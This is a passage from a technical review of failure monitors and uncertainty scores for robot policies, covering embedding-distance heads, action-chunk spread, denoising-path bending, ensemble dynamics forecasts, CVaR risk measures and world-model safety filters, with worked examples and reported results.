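Keller and colleagues tested SmolVLA on LIBERO-10, the ten long tasks on which Römer and colleagues had tested velocity-field disagreement between two policies. They trained the policies with three random seeds. The rank correlation between a task's average score and its success rate, with the sign reversed, was 0.77 for the context head and 0.75 for both the decoder head and the two-policy ensemble. With three seeds, such small differences are weak evidence that one method is better. The context head had a clearer lead in linear correlation, at 0.82 against 0.64.

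The larger advantage was shorter computing time. Scoring 500 starting scenes took 0.8 GPU-minutes with the context head, 8.9 with the decoder head and 38.8 with the ensemble. The saving on a moving robot may be smaller, since Römer and colleagues' second policy added only 89 milliseconds to each chunk. A monitor that runs throughout a task also needs support points from the middle of the demonstrations. Keller and colleagues stored every tenth frame, which gave about 10,000 points. Factorisation time grows with the cube of the number of points, and they did not test larger sets.

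The heads also helped to choose new demonstrations. After 75 requests, the policy guided by the context head succeeded in 65.7% of runs, about four percentage points more than the one guided by the ensemble. Some of this gain may come from avoiding repeats, because the released software sometimes requested a demonstration the policy already had. This never happened with the heads, since a stored observation scores almost zero, but about six of the 75 requests were repeats with the ensemble and about 29 with random selection.

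Keller and colleagues then tested whether they could use the scores to decide when to hand a task to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human helper. The stronger policy succeeded in about 80% of runs, while the original policy succeeded in 24% at the start and about half after ten rounds of extra demonstrations. A handover raises the success rate by 60 percentage points if the original policy succeeds 20% of the time and the stronger one 80%, but gains nothing if both succeed half the time. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is the best choice in hindsight, the context head scored 0.50, the decoder head 0.51 and the ensemble 0.48.

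### The demonstration-count baseline

None of these results shows that the scores do more than identify tasks with few demonstrations. Keller and colleagues checked this with a baseline that ignores the robot's observations. It gives a task with $n$ demonstrations the score $1/(1+n)$, so a task with none scores 1 and a task with 49 scores 0.02. The baseline's correlation with success was 0.82, stronger than that of either head or the ensemble, and it reached 0.52 in the handover test.

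The count tracked success best at the start, with a linear correlation of 0.997. At that point, the policy succeeded in 70 to 88% of runs on the three tasks it had demonstrations for and almost never on the rest. Among nine uncertainty scores, those that tracked the count most closely also tracked success most closely.

The demonstration count is useless for a new task or an altered scene, where nobody knows how many relevant demonstrations the policy was trained on. A distance score can estimate this from the observation itself. Once a robot has started a familiar task, though, the risk assessment has to predict whether the current attempt will fail, and a correlation between task averages provides almost no evidence about individual attempts.

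Within tasks, the scores predicted failure poorly under standard conditions. After ten rounds of extra demonstrations, the AUROC for predicting failure from the opening scene was 0.61 for the decoder head and 0.57 for the context head, not much better than the ensemble's 0.55. In the handover test, the best within-task result was 0.11, again from the decoder head.

Keller and colleagues ran each policy three times from every start to measure how much chance contributed to this. After the ten rounds, about 44% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between runs from the same start, which no score computed beforehand could predict. If half of a task's starts fail 30% of the time and the other half 50%, even a score that ranked every start correctly would have an AUROC of only about 0.60.

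Keller and colleagues measured the effect of this noise by ranking starts by how much a handover had helped in one run, then testing that ranking on the other two runs, where it scored only 0.27. The standard starts are too similar, and the runs too variable, to show which uncertainty score works best within a task. They recommend that researchers report the demonstration count as a baseline, repeat runs from the same start, and include changes known to affect the outcome.

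### Detecting controlled changes

Keller and colleagues ran a second experiment, as they had advised, using policies trained on all ten tasks. They made 17 kinds of change to the opening scenes and measured how well each score separated changed scenes from normal ones. The average AUROC was 0.86 for the decoder head, 0.81 for the context head and 0.80 for the ensemble. For 12 changes introduced during a run, the averages were 0.79, 0.80 and 0.76, respectively.

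They also built heads that each read a single input (one camera, the instruction or the robot's state) before the policy combines it with the others. The table gives the AUROC for some of the changes, with the best of these heads in the second column.

| Change | Best single-input head | Context head | Decoder head | Two-policy ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typing error in the instruction | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
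| Wrist camera blacked out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reported gripper position wrong by 3 cm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Target object moved by 10 cm | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Target object rotated by 90° | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Another task's instruction, naming absent objects | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The wrong gripper position shows why single-input heads can be worth adding. The context head, which combines eight numbers about the robot's state with 2,880 numbers about the images and instruction, never detected the error, while the head that read only the robot's state detected it every time. An alarm from that head would also give a technician a place to start looking, although the unfamiliar input may not be the cause of the failure.

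Single-input heads cannot detect an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts. For example, an instruction to pick up a book is familiar, and so is a table with only mugs on it, but that table has no book to pick up. The heads that read the policy's combined representation detected such mismatches well.

### When unfamiliar inputs are harmless

The scores generally detected a change better when it lowered the success rate more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79, but there were large exceptions. Mild image noise raised the score of the head on the wrist camera without any observed drop in the success rate. The decoder head detected some changes almost perfectly even though they lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, and it detected others equally well that made every run fail. It detected some changes to the objects in the scene only moderately well, although they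 lowered the success rate by about 40 points.

Distance to the training data does not always match the risk of failure, because the score measures distance in an embedding, while success depends on what the robot has to do. A typing error gives the policy an instruction it has never received, but the correct motion is still the one it learned. If the target moves 10 cm, the scene may look fairly similar to the training scenes, but the learned motion now ends in the wrong place.

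Distance scores can therefore cause many unnecessary interruptions, like logpZO's frequent false alarms on Römer and colleagues' real arm. When Xu and colleagues crumpled a towel or changed its colour but kept the old thresholds, most scores also flagged many of the successful runs. They point out that some of these runs were slow and jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. *EqC* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by testing monitors only against task outcomes, so an alarm in an unfamiliar but successful run counts as an error.

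Detecting an unfamiliar scene also doesn't establish that help would improve the outcome. Keller and colleagues repeated the handover test with altered scenes and a helper policy trained on the same kinds of alteration. With the wrist camera blacked out, the helper succeeded in 50% of runs and the original policy in none. With heavily reworded instructions, the helper succeeded in 58% and the original policy in 13%. But moving the main camera reduced the performance of both policies about equally, and when something partly hid the target object, the helper's success rate was nine percentage points lower than the original policy's.

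The scores worked much better here than in the standard scenes. The decoder head reached 0.46 within tasks, compared with 0.40 for both the context head and the ensemble. This test was favourable because the helper had practised on the same alterations. Keller and colleagues tested only one small VLA, in simulation, and did not measure false-alarm rates over whole runs or how early an alarm would come. They also did not compare their heads with the ordinary Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance, so it is unclear how much the Gaussian process adds.

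Distance scores can also miss failures that begin in familiar scenes. For example, a cup that is about to slip can look exactly like one the robot is holding securely. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a familiar observation may precede a failure, and *EqC* lists slipping contacts, hidden objects and accumulated control errors as common causes of failure under normal conditions.

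## Measuring the spread of the actions a policy proposes

A monitor can also check the policy's own output for signs of trouble. A flow or diffusion policy usually produces a different action chunk for each noise sample, so the monitor can run the policy on one observation with, say, 32 noise samples and measure how much the chunks differ. This method doesn't need a second policy or stored demonstrations.

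A graphics card can compute the chunks in parallel, but the extra time depends heavily on the software. For the VLA π0.5 on an A100, a data-centre GPU, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) measured an increase from 266 to 296 milliseconds per decision. With the same policy and type of GPU, *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues, 2026) measured 68 milliseconds for one chunk and 583 milliseconds for an estimate from 20 chunks.

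### Variance and entropy

Variance, the obvious measure of spread, is misleading when several different actions are good. Suppose an action is a single number, where −1 takes the gripper round a mug on the left and +1 takes it round on the right. A policy that outputs −1 or +1 with equal probability has a variance of 1, although both actions are good. A policy that outputs values uniformly between −1 and +1 often hits the mug, but its variance is only 1/3.

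Entropy puts the two policies in the right order. The monitor divides the interval into eight equal bins, counts the share of samples $p_b$ in each, and computes

$$H = -\sum_b p_b \ln p_b$$

The first policy fills two bins equally and has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. The second fills all eight equally and has an entropy of ln 8, or 2.08. Römer and colleagues' comparison uses bins this way to compute action-chunk entropy. The bins must be narrow enough to separate the good actions from the bad ones, because with only two bins both policies would score ln 2.

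Some entropy formulas have the same problem as variance. In *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that movements follow a Gaussian distribution and compute the entropy from their covariance. For a single number with variance $\sigma^2$, this gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, which is 1.42 for the first policy and 0.87 for the second.

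Liang and colleagues use the entropy to decide how many actions of a chunk the robot carries out before it plans again. They end the chunk where the average entropy rises most sharply. On simulated kitchen tasks, this raised the success rate of Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 from 59.7% to 62.0%. Always executing eight actions instead of the default 16 raised it to 61.2%, so using the entropy added only 0.8 percentage points.

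### Comparing successive chunks

Action chunks usually overlap in time. If a policy predicts 16 actions and the robot carries out eight before planning again, the last eight actions of the old chunk cover the same period as the first eight of the new one. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares these overlapping parts using statistical measures of temporal action consistency (STAC), in a monitor called Sentinel.

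They reason that a policy implicitly predicts what the robot will encounter while it carries out a chunk of actions. This prediction should be accurate in familiar conditions, so the next chunk continues the same plan. When conditions are unfamiliar, the robot is more likely to observe something the policy didn't predict, and the plan changes.

STAC compares batches of samples, because two single chunks can differ by chance. The monitor draws 32 to 256 chunks at each planning step and keeps the overlapping parts. If $X$ and $X'$ are random samples from the old batch, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the new one, one version of the distance between the batches is

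$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)], \qquad k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{\beta}\right)$$

The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical actions and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by $\beta$. The monitor adds up $D$ over the rollout and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

In the mug example, let the similarity be 1 for two paths on the same side and 0 for paths on opposite sides.

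- If all the chunks go left at both planning steps, $D = 1 + 1 - 2 = 0$.
- If half go left at first, and all go left once the robot has started moving that way, $D = 0.5 + 1 - 1 = 0.5$.
- If all go left at first and all go right at the next step, $D = 1 + 1 - 0 = 2$.

The score of 0.5 comes from a policy that did nothing wrong, since it had two good options and the robot started on one of them. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* criticizes STAC for typically giving high scores when a policy settles on one way of doing the task. A score of 2 can also be harmless, for instance if someone moves the mug and the robot has to go round the other side. The threshold allows for the changes of plan that are usual in successful runs, but an extra one can cause a false alarm.

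The opposite error can occur when the samples stay evenly split between left and right. Then $D = 0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 0$, even though the robot may jerk from side to side as it carries out a new random sample each time.

On a simulated task in which two robots close a box, STAC caught 99% of failures with a 6% false alarm rate, while the variance of the policy's output caught 26% with a 4% false alarm rate. On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, STAC caught eight of ten failures and variance caught six, each with one false alarm in ten successful runs. However, STAC's summed score tends to grow with every planning step, so some of its success may come from failed runs lasting longer than successful ones.

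STAC does much worse when a policy fails while acting consistently, for example by letting go of a cloth before it reaches the object it should cover. In tests with mostly this type of failure, STAC detected only 44% of failures. Sentinel therefore also has a vision-language model check a video of the run for progress, which raised the detection rate to 93%. On Römer and colleagues' real arm, STAC and action-chunk entropy both did poorly, with balanced accuracies between 0.43 and 0.54, where guessing would give 0.50.

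### Learned variance in the flow

A policy can also learn to output a variance along with its actions, which avoids sampling many chunks. *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman, 2026) does this with a method called UA-Flow. At each denoising step, the network outputs a direction and a variance $\sigma_\tau^2$ for every element. The network is trained with a version of the Gaussian loss that depth networks use.

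The monitor needs the variance of the finished chunk, so UA-Flow carries it through the denoising steps. For one element with variance $P$ and a step of size $\delta$, the update is approximately

$$P_{\tau+\delta} = P_\tau + (\sigma_\tau\delta)^2 + 2\delta\,J_\tau P_\tau$$

$J_\tau$ measures how much the predicted direction changes when the partly denoised element changes. The second term adds the new error from this step. The third term shrinks earlier errors where nearby denoising paths converge and enlarges them where the paths separate. $P$ starts at zero because the initial noise is known.

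The second term treats errors at different steps as independent, as BayesDiff does, so here too the variance shrinks as the number of steps grows.

Han and colleagues tested UA-Flow only on image generation. Images with high variance tended to have lower quality and to be further from the training data. They also found that an existing flow model could be fine-tuned to output the variance without losing quality.

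Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026) brought the idea to robots in *LM-X*, a VLA with about six billion parameters trained on more than 20,000 hours of real robot data, including over 1,000 hours of failed runs. LM-X's variance includes a part that UA-Flow removes. The training target $A - \epsilon$ varies even for a perfect network, because many pairs of chunk and noise give the same mixture. UA-Flow estimates this unavoidable variance and corrects for it in the loss, so that the remaining variance reflects the network's own error. LM-X does not make this correction, so its variance also rises where demonstrators acted differently from one another. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that it does not isolate epistemic uncertainty.

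In tests on seven real tasks, the variance identified chunks with unusually large errors, scoring 0.59 for area under the precision-recall curve. An error counted as large if it exceeded the 90th percentile on separate data, so guessing would score about 0.1. Failure warnings relied on sudden rises in the variance instead of its level, with a threshold that gave 10% false alarms. The alarm came on average 1.54 seconds before the onset of failure, longer than the 0.9 seconds the robot in the earlier braking example needed to stop. But the variance can also rise suddenly at a difficult moment that goes well. In one precision task, the warning came on while the robot aimed at a small part and again as it began to insert it, then cleared once the part was in place.

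### The bending of a denoising path

*The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates spread from the denoising steps a flow policy already takes to produce one chunk. If the policy can produce only one chunk for an observation, the path from noise to that chunk is straight. The derivation uses the same mixing rule as before, where $x$ is the partly denoised chunk.

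1. The mixing rule is $x = (1-\tau)\epsilon + \tau A$. Solving it for $\epsilon$ turns the training target $A - \epsilon$ into $(A-x)/(1-\tau)$.
2. Many chunks $A$ could have led to the same $x$, and training with squared error makes the network predict the average target. The predicted direction is therefore $v = \big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid x] - x\big)/(1-\tau)$, which points from $x$ to the average of the chunks that are still possible.
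3. If only one chunk $a^*$ is possible, that average is always $a^*$. The path is then $x = (1-\tau)\epsilon + \tau a^*$, and substituting this into the formula gives $v = a^* - \epsilon$.

The last expression does not contain $\tau$, so the predicted velocity is the same at every step. For example, if the noise is −1 and the only possible action is 3, the velocity is 4, and four steps of size 1/4 move the sample from −1 to 0, 1, 2 and then 3.

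When several chunks are possible, their average shifts as the path approaches one of them. For example, suppose the policy outputs −1 or +1 with equal probability and the noise is 0.5. Both actions are possible at first and their average is 0, so the path moves down towards 0 before turning back and ending at +1. The four predicted directions are −0.50, −0.28, 0.48 and 2.30.

Rao and colleagues call their score denoising acceleration. It adds up the changes between successive directions $v_t$ over the first $p$ steps and divides by the average speed:

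$$\mathrm{accel}_p = \frac{1}{\bar s}\Big(\|v_1-v_0\| + \|v_2-v_1\| + \dots + \|v_{p-1}-v_{p-2}\|\Big), \qquad \bar s = \frac{\|v_0\| + \|v_1\| + \dots + \|v_{p-1}\|}{p}$$

The path to the single action has a bending score of 0, and the path to +1 has a score of 3.1 over its four steps. Calculating the score requires no extra run of the network. However, the policy that scores 3.1 proposes two good actions, so bending, like variance, can be high even when all the proposed actions are good.

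To check the score, Rao and colleagues drew several chunks from the same observation and recorded the largest distance between any two. Across 12 combinations of policy and benchmark, the rank correlation between this distance and the score of the full path ranged from 0.38 to 0.83. Stopping at the best step for each combination changed the range to 0.59 to 0.84, but they chose that step using the same data. Stopping early helps because the formula for $v$ divides by $1-\tau$, which magnifies small errors near the end of the path.

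They then used the score, without the last step, to detect failures in eight simulated settings and on a real two-armed robot that sorted medical supplies. The table gives the share of failures each method caught with thresholds set for 10% false alarms.

| Method | Average of nine settings | Worst setting | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising acceleration | 69% | 40% | 94% |
| Straightness of the path | 65% | 42% | 72% |
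| Classifier trained on successes and failures (SAFE) | 64% | 23% | 38% |
| Action-chunk entropy, 32 samples | 58% | 25% | 79% |
| STAC, 32 samples | 57% | 6% | 38% |
| Unfamiliarity of the input (logpZO) | 46% | 21% | 89% |

On the real robot, the two sampling methods used 16 samples instead of 32. STAC's worst result came from a policy that finishes each chunk before planning again, which leaves no overlap to compare. The trained methods learned from at most 32 rollouts, so they might do better with more data.

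The alarm accumulates evidence over the whole run, so long runs again have more chances to set it off. In one simulated setting, successful runs averaged 15.5 chunks, while failed runs lasted 28, 30 or 52. The comparison did not include a simple timeout, so it is hard to tell how much the bending itself contributed. The alarms came 17 to 34 chunks before the failed runs ended, but they may still have come after the failure began. In one run, the robot dropped a pitcher, and the score rose only after the pitcher had slipped.

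Rao and colleagues also computed a separate score for each arm. When an operator covered the left wrist camera, the left arm largely stalled and its alarm went off after 1.2 seconds, while the right arm's went off after 16.5 seconds. A technician would therefore know which side to check first.

### Separating the choice of strategy from the chosen path

The denoising steps also contain enough information to separate a choice between good strategies from uncertainty about how to carry one out. *Uncertainty in a Single Pass* (2026) derives an exact formula for how much the finished chunk can still vary, given the partly denoised chunk $x$:

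$$\mathrm{Cov}(A \mid x) = \frac{(1-\tau)^2}{\tau}\Big(I + (1-\tau)\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\Big)$$

The derivative shows whether nearby paths are converging. If they converge as fast as they would towards a single chunk, the two terms in the bracket cancel and the remaining variance is zero.

This ranks the two policies in the mug example correctly. Three quarters of the way along the path to +1, the remaining variance is about 0.0002, because −1 is no longer a realistic outcome. For the policy that outputs any value between −1 and +1, the remaining variance is still about 0.11 near the middle of the interval.

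Ben-Ami and colleagues applied the formula to π0.5. In one test task, the robot had to put two moka pots on a stove and could start with either. Gaussian entropy from sampled chunks was much higher on this task than on others, while the remaining variance was only slightly higher. When they used each score to decide how often to replan, the robot succeeded 75% of the time with either score, but needed 14.7% fewer planning steps with the remaining variance. Their method took 204 milliseconds per chunk, about a third of the time needed to sample 20 chunks but three times as long as running the policy alone.

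### Unanimous but wrong

Sampling measures how much the actions vary while the network's weights stay fixed. This is the within-model term of the variance formula in the first section, which people interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. Rao and colleagues agree that the spread describes ambiguity in the actions and doesn't measure gaps in the policy's knowledge.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Rao and colleagues found that several distinct actions were possible in π0.5 mostly near contact, when the gripper could close now or slightly later. The spread can rise at every normal grasp, so their alarm goes off only when the score stays above its usual level.

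A policy can also propose similar actions that are all wrong. In one of Rao and colleagues' failed runs, the robot was supposed to turn off a burner but turned on a different one, and the score stayed low throughout. The mistake probably arose when the policy processed the instruction, before it began to generate actions, so drawing more chunks would not have revealed it. The score also missed failures in precise tasks, such as pressing a small microwave button, where an error too small to stand out can ruin the attempt.

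Römer and colleagues' results suggest that spread is a poor indicator of which tasks a policy has learned. For the three policies they tested, the rank correlations between a task's average action-chunk entropy and its failure rate were 0.31, 0.14 and −0.29, well below those for disagreement between two policies. The third policy tended to fail less often on tasks with more spread.

Even so, unfamiliar inputs often increase the spread. The network learns to turn different noise samples into sensible actions only for observations like those in the demonstrations. For other observations, nothing in the training makes the paths from noise to action converge, and Rao and colleagues' plots show sharply curved paths that end far apart. An unfamiliar scene may also resemble several training scenes, and the samples could then mix actions from all of them.

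Researchers have observed this tendency, but no theorem guarantees it. If feature collapse leaves the policy unable to tell a glass tumbler from a mug, all 32 chunks may contain the same mug grip.

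## Computing risk by predicting what happens next

The spread of a policy's proposed actions can be the same whether the gripper is over an empty table or beside a row of wine glasses, although a mistake beside the glasses does far more damage. A monitor can account for consequences by simulating many possible futures and scoring the outcome of each. This requires a dynamics model, which predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. A world model does the same from camera images, usually in a compressed form.

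### Simulating futures with an ensemble

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, an influential method for forecasting the result of a planned sequence of actions. It trains five networks on recorded motion, and each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state.

1. It makes 20 copies of the robot's current state, called particles, and assigns them to the networks, for example four to each.
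2. Each particle's network predicts a mean and a variance for the state after the first action, and the computer draws a random state from that distribution.
3. The computer repeats this for the next action, starting from wherever each particle ended up, until the plan ends.

This produces 20 possible futures. Suppose a wall is 15 cm from the gripper. The particles of four networks stop after about 11 cm, but those of the fifth travel 18 cm, so four of the 20 futures end in a collision. The spread among one network's particles is aleatoric, and the spread between the networks' averages is epistemic.

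This separation works only if each particle keeps its network for the whole forecast. If every particle switches to a random network at each step, errors that should add up partly cancel, as they did in BayesDiff. When the networks' predictions differ by a constant 1 cm per step (one standard deviation), switching gives a spread of only 4.5 cm after 20 steps, instead of 20 cm. Chua and colleagues tried both versions and found that the propagation method made little difference to their robots' performance. The method matters more for a monitor, because its risk score depends directly on the spread.

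PETS is itself a controller. It simulates many action sequences, picks the one with the best average reward, carries out its first action and plans again. On a simulated running robot, it needed 1/8 as much data as one leading reinforcement learning method and 1/125 as much as another. Although PETS estimates both kinds of uncertainty, it optimises only the expected cost, as Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mind the Uncertainty*. It can therefore choose a plan that usually works very well but occasionally wrecks the robot.

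### Turning simulated futures into a risk score

The collision probability is the share of futures in which the robot hits something within the forecast period. A chance constraint limits such a probability, for example to at most 1% in the next two seconds.

If some accidents are worse than others, each future needs a cost $Z$. The value at risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the lowest cost that at most a share $\alpha$ of futures exceed. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$:

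$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z>z)\le\alpha\}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_s(Z)\,ds$$

Suppose that of 100 simulated futures, 95 have a cost of 0, four have a cost of 10 and one has a cost of 100. The table also covers the case where the worst future has a cost of 1,000 instead.

| Measure | Worst future costs 100 | Worst future costs 1,000 |
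|---|---|---|
| Probability of any cost | 5% | 5% |
| Mean cost | 1.4 | 10.4 |
| VaR at 5% | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at 5% | 28 | 208 |

The VaR is zero because exactly five futures in 100 have a cost above zero. At a level of 4%, it would rise to 10. Neither the VaR nor the probability changes if the cost of the worst accident is ten times higher. Some papers label the same tail 95% instead of 5%, so it is worth checking which convention a paper uses.

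Twenty particles are too few to estimate small risks. If the true collision probability is 1%, all 20 will miss the obstacle 82% of the time, and the CVaR at 5% depends only on the worst particle. Vlastelica and colleagues instead fit a Gaussian distribution to the particles at each future step and calculate how much of it lies inside a forbidden region. This can estimate probabilities far below one in 20 without thousands of particles.

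The Gaussian fit is inaccurate when the futures split into groups. In the earlier mug example, with half the particles at −1 and half at +1, the fitted Gaussian gives a 16% collision probability for a mug that extends from −0.2 to 0.2, although no particle touches it. Vlastelica and colleagues also apply their limit to each step separately. If the probability is 1% at each of 20 steps, the risk for the whole forecast could be from 1% to 20%. Counting complete futures avoids both problems but needs more particles.

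### Which risk measure a robot should use

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, imagine an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit enough money to cover possible damage. The size of the deposit measures the risk, and they argue that any sensible rule for setting it should have six properties.

- If one robot costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its deposit is at least as large.
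- A fixed extra cost raises the deposit by the same amount.
- Doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits.
- If their costs always rise and fall together, they need exactly that sum.
- Two robots with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit.

A popular measure, the mean plus the variance, lacks the first property. Suppose one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The first controller is never worse, yet it scores 3.75 and the second scores 3.44. The robot would therefore choose the second, because its costs are less spread out.

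VaR lacks the fourth property and can fail to account for disasters. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, a controller's cost is 1 or 2 with a probability of 40% each, and 3 with a probability of 20%. An alternative lowers the middle cost to 1.99 and raises the highest to ten billion. The VaR at 30% is 2 for the original and 1.99 for the alternative, so a robot that minimises VaR would choose the alternative despite its 20% chance of disaster.

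CVaR has all six properties, and so do the mean and the worst case. Every measure with these properties is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. Majumdar and Pavone call these measures distortion risk metrics, while *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls them coherent distortion risk measures. These properties don't determine how large a tail to average, so the engineer still has to choose a level, such as 1%, 5% or 40%.

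The paper that makes this argument still describes chance constraints as suitable for events that either happen or don't, such as a collision. It also leaves open whether the two properties about combined costs make sense for low-level control. A humanoid robot can't keep its torso upright and its gaze steady as two separate tasks, so there are no separate deposits to compare.

Decisions based on CVaR can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose a robot accepts a plan if the average cost of the worst two thirds of outcomes is at most 10. After one step it will be in situation A or B, with equal probability. In A, the cost is 20, 0 or 0 with equal probability, and the worst two thirds average 10. In B, the cost is always 10, so the plan is acceptable in both situations. Before the step, however, the six equally likely costs are 20, 10, 10, 10, 0 and 0, and the worst four average 12.5. The robot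 therefore rejects a plan that it is certain to find acceptable one step later.

Majumdar and Pavone propose fixing this by applying the measure one step at a time. The risk is 10 in A and 10 in B, so it is also 10 beforehand. They concede that the result of such nested calculations is harder to interpret than a plain average of the worst outcomes. A plain CVaR over a short, fixed period seems better for an alarm, because operators need to understand the number.

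### When the models disagree

Suppose one of five models predicts a 20% chance of collision and the other four predict 0%. The average is 4% and the worst case is 20%. If the limit is 5%, the robot proceeds if it uses the average and stops if it uses the worst case.

For a single run, the average of the five models' predictions is the correct probability if the models are equally plausible. The worst case ignores how plausible each model is, so one badly trained network is enough to stop the robot. It also tends to rise as the ensemble grows, because each added model might predict a higher risk. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, warns that planning for the worst case can sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to guard against a very unlikely one.

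On the other hand, averaging the five models assumes that they are equally plausible, which nobody knows, and using the worst case doesn't require that assumption. There is more reason to use the worst case when the robot repeats a movement, because epistemic uncertainty makes failures correlated. If the robot makes the same movement 50 times, there is an 80% chance of no collisions and a 20% chance of about ten, which an operator can't tell from the average of 4%.

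A compromise is to average the two highest of the five predictions, which gives 10%. This is a CVaR over the models. Rigter proposes a single CVaR that covers both uncertainty about the model and randomness in the outcome.

Averaging the five networks' predictions is reasonable if the robot might knock over a plastic cup. If it might crush someone's hand, the highest prediction is a better basis for stopping, provided the engineer has checked each network on held-out data. Neither method helps if all five networks are wrong in the same way.

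### Legged robots that learn caution in simulation

Forecasting every footstep would take a lot of computation, so designers of legged robots often run the simulation during training instead. Brunner, Miki and colleagues did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in *Learning a Risk-Averse Locomotion Policy from Uncertainty Estimates*. They first trained a policy with perfect information about simulated terrain, then a second policy to imitate it using noisy measurements. The second policy also estimates the terrain around the robot and the variance of that estimate, using an ensemble and dropout. Finally, they used reinforcement learning in simulation to train it to respond to the variance, for example by slowing down or taking smaller steps.

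On the real robot, the policy did not step off a box because the sensors could not measure the ground beyond the edge. When the researchers taped over the front depth camera, the robot did not walk forward until its side cameras had covered the area ahead.

In simulation, Brunner and colleagues made 20 runs at each noise level and counted how often the robot refused to enter an area with noisy terrain readings. A policy with the variance estimate began refusing at lower noise levels than one without it. The ground was flat, so every refusal was unnecessary. The test shows that the variance estimate made the policy more cautious, but not that the policy could tell dangerous ground from safe ground.

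Other legged robots learn the distribution of future rewards instead of only their average. In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) use a single parameter to make ANYmal more or less cautious. The system in *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) switches policies when the middle half of the predicted distribution becomes wide. These distributions describe randomness in the training environments, so they may be wrong on ground the simulator never included.

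*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) relies less on predictions when the robot meets new terrain. It trains a family of policies with different CVaR limits, and the robot chooses among them by trying them out. On a real Unitree Go2, this procedure found the best policy for unknown terrain within two minutes. Across eight unfamiliar simulated settings, the risk-aware policy achieved nearly twice the average and worst-case-tail performance of the alternatives. However, the robot has to walk on the new terrain to choose a policy, so the method can't identify danger before the first step.

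### Collision risk from human speed

A robot can also estimate the consequences of an error from how carefully people move. Oh and Matsubara (2024), in *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks*, use the fact that people slow down in tight spaces. A network learns the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the demonstrator's speed in each state, and an ensemble of policies provides the variance of the proposed action. The collision risk is precision times policy variance:

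$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{\mu+\sigma}\times \text{policy variance}$$

Suppose the demonstrator moves at 20 cm/s in open space, with a standard deviation of 5 cm/s, and at 4 cm/s near a peg, with a standard deviation of 1 cm/s. The same disagreement between policies then counts five times as much near the peg.

In tests on a real arm, the robot handed control to a person whenever the score was high, then learned from that person's corrections. Four people trained it to reach for a shaft between obstacles and to thread a ring onto a peg with 2 mm of clearance. During training, 100% of runs succeeded on both tasks, compared with 41% and 40% when the score was policy variance alone. The robot also handed over control less often, about 11 times instead of 17 on the shaft task and 16 times instead of 20 on the ring task.

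These success rates include human help, and the researchers set the threshold so that the robot would request help in about half the training states. The score has no natural unit and can't be read as a collision probability. The score also depends on careful demonstrators. Oh and Matsubara acknowledge that if someone rushes through a narrow gap, the robot learns to treat the gap as wide.

### Filtering actions with a world model

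Forecasting from images is harder because the model has to predict how a whole scene will change. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a system for this called UNISafe. Its world model compresses each camera image into a latent state $z$, a list of numbers, and predicts the next latent state for any action. A classifier trained on labelled frames outputs a safety margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if a failure, such as a toppled block, has occurred.

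A forecast of the next state alone is not enough, because a robot can be doomed before anything has gone wrong. Once a glass has slipped from the gripper, it is still intact, but no action can save it. UNISafe therefore learns a safety value that looks further ahead. Apart from a discount factor used in training, it is

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

where $z'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The value is the smallest safety margin the robot will encounter even if it always takes the safest action. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable according to the model. If the policy proposes an action that leads to a low value, the filter replaces it with the safest action it knows.

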